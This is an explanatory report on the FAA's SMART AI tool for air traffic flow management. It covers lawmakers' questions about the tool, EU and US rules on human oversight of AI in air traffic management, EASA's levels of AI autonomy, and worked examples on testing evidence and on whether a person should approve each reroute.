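Democrats in Congress sent three letters about SMART in less than seven weeks. On 9 October, more than two dozen of them asked the FAA to pause the Washington trial. On 13 October, 23 House Democrats asked the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, to examine the safety assessments and performance standards. They also questioned why the FAA had started in the congested airspace around the capital instead of somewhere simpler. On 24 November, 24 House Democrats asked the FAA what justified the nationwide expansion.

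The table compares their main questions with what officials had said publicly by the end of the 1 December hearing.

| Question | Public answer |
|---|---|
| How did the FAA test SMART? | Officials described phased operational testing, without publishing the results. |
| Why did it expand SMART 50 days into a 90-day validation period? | Aviation companies and groups wanted to try it on routes outside the Washington region. |
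| Which benchmarks did SMART have to meet? | Bedford named none, but said a safety officer was part of the project. |
| What happens if SMART fails? | It is separate from controllers' systems. Officials gave no backup plan for the people who use its advice. |
| Who is responsible if its advice contributes to an accident? | Officials said that people make the decisions, but not which of the reviewers would be responsible. |

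Bedford's reason for expanding early has some merit. Fifty autumn days around one city include only a few kinds of weather, so trying more regions should improve the validation. He also told the subcommittee that validation was continuing, so the nationwide rollout is part of the test. But the FAA could have set a standard for the first stage before it began, such as a maximum error in SMART's forecasts of sector traffic. Without one, nobody outside the agency can tell what result would have stopped the expansion. Duffy had also promised at the launch to "slow roll" the program.

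The FAA's main safety argument is that SMART does not feed the equipment controllers use. The agency ruled SMART out as a cause of the 13 November ground stop for the same reason, according to AVweb's *Lawmakers Question FAA's Nationwide AI Rollout*. This separation protects strongly against the danger NATS feared in 2023, a wrong route on a controller's screen, but less against bad flow advice. The 1990 flow programme for Kennedy helped create the queue in which Avianca 052 ran low on fuel, even though it put no false data on controllers' screens.

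Although SMART is separate from controllers' equipment, the FAA plans for it to work within FMDS, the system that flow managers at the Command Center are to use to adjust schedules and routes. Once FMDS replaces the old system, a SMART failure could be harder to work around than it is now, when staff can carry on without SMART.

Representative Rick Larsen was not satisfied with the FAA's assurances that SMART leaves controllers' procedures unchanged. If they were true, he argued, "we should be hearing the same from key aviation labor groups", but he was hearing the opposite. The November letter also mentioned reports that the FAA may have retaliated against staff who warned that the rollout was moving too fast to be safe. Nobody has publicly proved this, and the FAA declined to comment, according to CNA's *US lawmakers raise alarm at FAA decision to deploy aviation AI tool*. If the reports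 are true, the retaliation also weakens the review process, because a manager who expects retaliation for criticising SMART may be slower to reject its advice.

The lawmakers had asked for answers by 30 November. The FAA said it would respond directly, but no written reply or safety assessment was public by the hearing on 1 December. At the hearing, Hank Johnson, a Georgia Democrat, pressed Bedford for testing and evaluation and worried that "we are beginning to confuse speed with progress", The Atlanta Journal-Constitution reports. The original 90 days, counted from the launch, would end on 20 December.

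Bedford gave the subcommittee one example of what SMART might do. A storm had moved faster than the FAA's weather picture showed, and 19 flights bound for Reagan National had to divert. He said SMART's forecasts could have helped planners find routes around the storm. The FAA could check this by running SMART on only the data available that day before the first diversion and publishing the routes it recommends. Flow managers who don't know the outcome could then say which routes they would have accepted.

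## European and US rules on human oversight of AI in air traffic management

FAA policy lets local managers reject SMART's advice. The European Union goes further by specifying in law what people must be able to do when they oversee certain AI systems, but that law barely applies directly to air traffic. Both the US and the EU rely mostly on older safety rules, plus newer AI guidance that is not yet mandatory.

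### What Article 14 requires

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, entered into force on 1 August 2024 and puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, a supplier must design such a system so that the people overseeing it can:

- understand its abilities and limits, and spot faults or unexpected behaviour;
- stay aware that they may rely on it too much;
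- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene, or stop it with a button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

The supplier has to provide these abilities only "as appropriate and proportionate", so a simple tool needs less than a complex one.

Reversing and stopping can be difficult in flow management. A manager can easily undo a reroute while the aircraft is at the gate. After take-off, a controller has to clear the flight back to its old route, and the crew must have enough fuel for it. A safe state is also hard to define. Suppose managers have accepted 40 reroutes around a storm and stop the program while it is working on another 20. Those 20 flights keep their original routes, some of which lead into the storm. Stopping is safe only if staff can handle those flights manually.

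Article 14 gives people the power to reject a recommendation but doesn't generally require them to approve each one. The exception is remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, where at least two competent people must normally confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it.

### How far the Act reaches air traffic

A system can be high-risk under the EU AI Act in two ways. Its use may be listed in Annex III, where the entry for critical infrastructure includes road traffic but not air traffic. Or it may be a safety component of a product covered by a law listed in Annex I. That annex includes the EU's main aviation safety law, Regulation 2018/1139, but only for unmanned aircraft and their equipment, according to the text reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. A flow management program therefore seems to fall outside both annexes.

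Article 14 does not apply directly even to drones. Under *Article 2* (artificialintelligenceact.eu), only the classification rule, a provision on real-world testing and the Act's closing articles apply to this group of products.

Those closing articles let the Act influence aviation rules indirectly. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 108* amends the aviation law, including its articles on air traffic management. When the Commission writes aviation rules about AI systems that are safety components, it must now take the Act's high-risk requirements, including Article 14, "into account". The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, extended this duty to seven more articles of the aviation law.

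A duty to take requirements "into account" is weaker than a duty to "apply" them. Under the 2026 regulation's preamble, the Commission is to allow for aviation's technical features and leave its existing certification system alone. The duty also falls on the Commission, so it doesn't help flow managers until the Commission adopts a rule. The Commission has had this duty since 27 July 2026, although suppliers of high-risk systems don't have to meet Article 14 until December 2027 or August 2028.

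#### Is flow advice a safety component?

The indirect route covers only safety components, which the 2026 regulation redefined. A component now qualifies if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. According to the preamble, systems intended solely for purposes such as performance optimisation or service efficiency have no safety function.

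A supplier could therefore argue that a reroute program has no safety purpose because it is meant to save fuel. The program could still meet the second half of the definition, which depends on whether its failure endangers people. If it undercounts the traffic in a sector and sends ten more flights there, for example, that failure may endanger people. The supplier would reply that controllers still keep the aircraft apart, which is a fairly strong argument for one extra flight but a weak one for ten, as the overloaded queue for Kennedy showed in 1990. The definition leaves room for either answer, so the Commission or a court may have to settle it.

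One duty in the Act probably does apply already. Organisations that use AI must take measures to support their staff's "AI literacy", whether or not the system is high-risk. The 2026 regulation weakened this duty, so employers no longer have to guarantee any particular level of knowledge.

### EASA's levels of AI

The EU's aviation safety agency, EASA, classifies AI by how it shares work with the person using it. EASA (2026) set out four levels in a paper for Asia-Pacific regulators. The flow management examples here are invented.

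| Level | What the AI does | Who has authority | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gathers and analyses information, with no link to decisions | People, as before | Removes faulty readings from weather data |
| 1 | Helps a person gather information, analyse it or decide | The person decides | Suggests a reroute for approval |
| 2 | Makes decisions or takes actions automatically | The AI acts, and a person oversees it | Sends the reroute unless a manager objects |
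| 3 | Operates with little or no human intervention at the time | The AI, within limits that people set beforehand | Reroutes flights overnight with nobody watching |

The same software could sit at Level 1, 2 or 3 depending on who has to press the button.

EASA wants explanations to suit the safety and operational context, so they differ by level, though it sets no fixed amount for each. At Level 1, a manager needs enough information to judge a suggestion before accepting it. At Level 2, the manager needs to know what the program is about to do and when to step in, so alerts matter more than reasons. At Level 3, most of the explanation would go to whoever reviews the decisions afterwards.

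EASA warns that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough. The person also needs a realistic role and training that covers alerts, override and recovery. *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, a set of slides by Waller, lists competence gaps and skill loss among the risks to assess. Those risks will probably grow with the AI level, because a manager who only supervises gets less practice at designing traffic flow measures.

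EASA has developed this guidance in non-binding concept papers. The second issue, from March 2024, covered Levels 1 and 2. EASA (2026) released a proposed third issue in June 2026 that extends to Level 3, where the user may be remote or absent. A Level 3 system therefore needs either automatic limits or someone who can halt it remotely. Comments on the proposed issue closed on 12 August 2026.

### The 2025 proposal and its status

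On 10 November 2025, EASA published its first formal rulemaking proposal on AI, Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07. It covers Levels 1 and 2 and contains detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, which EASA wrote in response to the AI Act's high-risk requirements. According to Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025), the consultation ran for three months, and EASA planned a second proposal in 2026 to fit the specifications into the rules for each part of aviation.

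The second proposal matters more for flow management, which Waller's slides list as a use of AI. EASA's terms of reference for the work include the existing EU regulations on air traffic management, ground equipment and controller licensing. A general AI standard has little force until one of those regulations requires organisations to meet it.

EASA's framework has four parts: trustworthiness analysis, AI assurance, human factors, and measures to reduce the remaining risk. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) explains that developers must also define an operational design domain, the range of conditions in which the AI has to work as expected. This domain guides which training data they collect.

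In September 2026, EASA still presented the specifications as a proposal. Its paper for the Asia-Pacific regulators did not mention the second one.

### The American approach

The FAA published its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* in 2024. It is a plan and creates no legal duties. It sets out principles for approving AI, mainly with aircraft and their operators in mind:

- Work within existing aviation safety rules as far as possible.
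- Start with low-risk uses and ask for more evidence as the risk rises.
- Distinguish "learned" AI, which stays fixed after training, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing in service.
- Avoid describing AI as if it were a person, because people remain responsible for what it does.

The roadmap has no equivalent of EASA's levels. The more important rules for flow management are the FAA's internal orders on safety management, which apply whether or not a system uses AI. Before making a change that could affect airspace safety, staff must describe it, identify the hazards, estimate each one's severity and likelihood, and reduce any unacceptable risk. They must then monitor the result. The orders bind FAA staff, but outsiders have little power to enforce them. The FAA writes the orders, manages the traffic and supervises itself through a separate office.

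Federal regulations also require airlines and some other companies to run safety management systems. Those regulations would cover an airline that adopts a reroute program for its own dispatchers, but not the FAA's flow managers.

The US rule closest to Article 14 comes from outside aviation. In April 2025, the White House budget office told federal agencies to test "high-impact" AI before using it, train its operators and ensure human oversight. AI counts as high-impact when its output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on rights or safety. The FAA could argue that SMART's output is not a principal basis for decisions because several groups of people review it first, but that argument depends on the quality of their reviews.

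| Rule | Binding in late 2026? | Covers flow advice that does not separate aircraft? |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 14 | Law, but suppliers need not comply yet | Not directly |
| Aviation law as amended by Article 108 | Yes, on the Commission | Only if the AI is a safety component |
| AI Act, AI literacy | Yes | Probably |
| EU flow management regulation of 2010 | Yes | Yes, it requires a safety assessment of significant changes |
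| EASA's 2025 proposal and concept papers | No | Potentially, once the air traffic rules refer to them |
| FAA roadmap | No | Its principles could apply, but its focus is aircraft |
| FAA safety management orders | Yes, on FAA staff | Yes, if the change could affect safety |
| White House memorandum of 2025 | Yes, on federal agencies | Only if the advice is a principal basis for decisions that affect safety |

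The general rules on safety assessment are therefore the binding rules that most clearly cover flow advice. They require organisations to study a new program's hazards, but they don't give a flow manager a specific right to understand, reverse or stop it.

### One reroute program under both approaches

Imagine a program that looks two hours ahead, finds sectors that will be overloaded and proposes new routes for some of the flights. A manager accepts, changes or rejects each proposal. The program makes about 100 proposals on an average day, and up to 50 an hour during storms. (All the numbers are invented.)

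EASA would probably place the rerouting program at Level 1. If the supplier later changed it to send each reroute automatically when the manager did not respond within ten minutes, it would move to Level 2, even though the forecasts and routes were the same. The FAA's process would not assign a level. Staff would instead identify what could go wrong, such as the program undercounting traffic or a frozen data feed showing an old storm, and then ask how much controllers could do about it.

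#### Evidence

Both approaches call for evidence that the program works in the conditions where people will use it. Suppose the regulator wants 95% confidence that no more than one proposal in 1,000 would overload a sector. If testers find no overloads at all, they need $n$ proposals such that

$$(1-0.001)^n \le 0.05, \qquad n \approx 3{,}000.$$

At 100 proposals a day, collecting 3,000 takes a month. But if only 150 of them come from stormy days, the same calculation shows only that the failure rate in storms is below about 2%, a standard 20 times weaker. The formula also assumes that the proposals are independent, which isn't true of 50 proposals based on one bad forecast. A supplier could meet the target with a month of fine weather, so EASA's questions about abnormal and edge-case conditions are important. Testers could add past storms by replaying recorded data, or the supplier could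 exclude severe storms from the operational design domain and have the program stop advising when one arrives.

If the supplier retrains the program every month, last month's results no longer fully apply. The FAA's distinction between learned AI, which is fixed, and learning AI, which keeps changing during use, is useful here because people can gather evidence about a fixed version while they use it.

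EASA also suggests that AI tools used by approved organisations may need no formal qualification if someone fully and independently verifies their output. A manager who checks each reroute against a separate traffic count arguably meets this condition, but one who glances at the program's own forecast and clicks "accept" does not. It isn't clear that the concession would cover a program giving live advice. If it did, an organisation could abuse it by adding a reviewer who has no time to check the output, and so avoid formally qualifying the program.

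#### Controls and records

To meet the requirements listed in Article 14, the manager's screen should show the expected traffic in each affected sector, the age of the weather data and a warning when conditions are outside the program's tested range. The manager should be able to reject or change one reroute without losing the others, and to cancel an accepted reroute at any time before the aircraft departs. A stop control should leave accepted reroutes in place and list every flight that still needs a decision. The FAA's hazard analysis could lead to the same controls only if FAA staff identified the problems they address.

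The AI Act also requires high-risk systems to log events automatically, and both EASA and the FAA expect monitoring after a system enters service. For each proposal, a useful log would hold:

- the version of the program and the data it used;
- what the manager saw, and for how long;
- the decision and the reason for it;
- the traffic that actually reached each sector.

Investigators need all of this to tell whether a bad reroute came from the forecast or the review. Managers may object to the timings because an employer could use them to discipline slow staff. The organisation should therefore agree beforehand who may see them.

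### Should a person approve every recommendation?

The case for having managers approve every proposal is strongest when a program is new, because nobody yet knows where it fails. A manager who knows that one sector is short of staff can catch a mistake before the aircraft leaves. Approval also makes it clear who was responsible and keeps managers in the habit of thinking about routes. It adds little work when a program makes only a few proposals a day, as SMART did in its Washington trial.

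The main argument against requiring human approval is that it can become a formality. *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, published by the International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP), quotes a warning that too many people see human oversight as "a panacea". Experiments have found that people check advice less well when they are busy. If a proper check takes three minutes, checking 50 proposals an hour requires two and a half reviewers, and a lone reviewer would have only 72 seconds for each.

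Europe has never required human approval of every automated flow decision. CASA gives flights better slots without it. But CASA is only partly comparable to a program trained on data, because it follows rules that people wrote and staff can predict its behaviour better.

An alternative is to require approval only for risky proposals, such as those that add a flight to a nearly full sector, and to check a random sample of the rest. Suppose 15 of the 50 proposals are risky by this test, and the reviewer also checks one in 20 of the others. Reviewing them takes about 50 minutes of each hour, which one person can just manage.

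Suppose also that a rushed reviewer catches 40% of unsafe proposals and an unhurried one catches 70%. Let $q$ be the share of unsafe proposals that the test flags. Ignoring the small sample, selective approval catches more than universal approval when

$$0.7q > 0.4, \qquad\text{or}\qquad q > 57\%.$$

If the test flags eight out of ten unsafe proposals, the unhurried reviewer catches between five and six of them, compared with four for the rushed one. But the test must not depend on the program's own forecast. If the program wrongly forecasts that a sector will be half empty, the test would not flag the flights sent there, which most need a check. An independent traffic count would avoid this.

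Selective approval would also move the program to Level 2, because the program would send the remaining reroutes by itself. The supplier would then need stronger evidence. It would be sensible to start with managers approving every reroute, log the results, and then exempt only the kinds of reroute that managers have properly checked and found sound, including during storms. A high acceptance rate is not evidence that the program is ready for selective approval if the log shows that managers approved most proposals within a few seconds.
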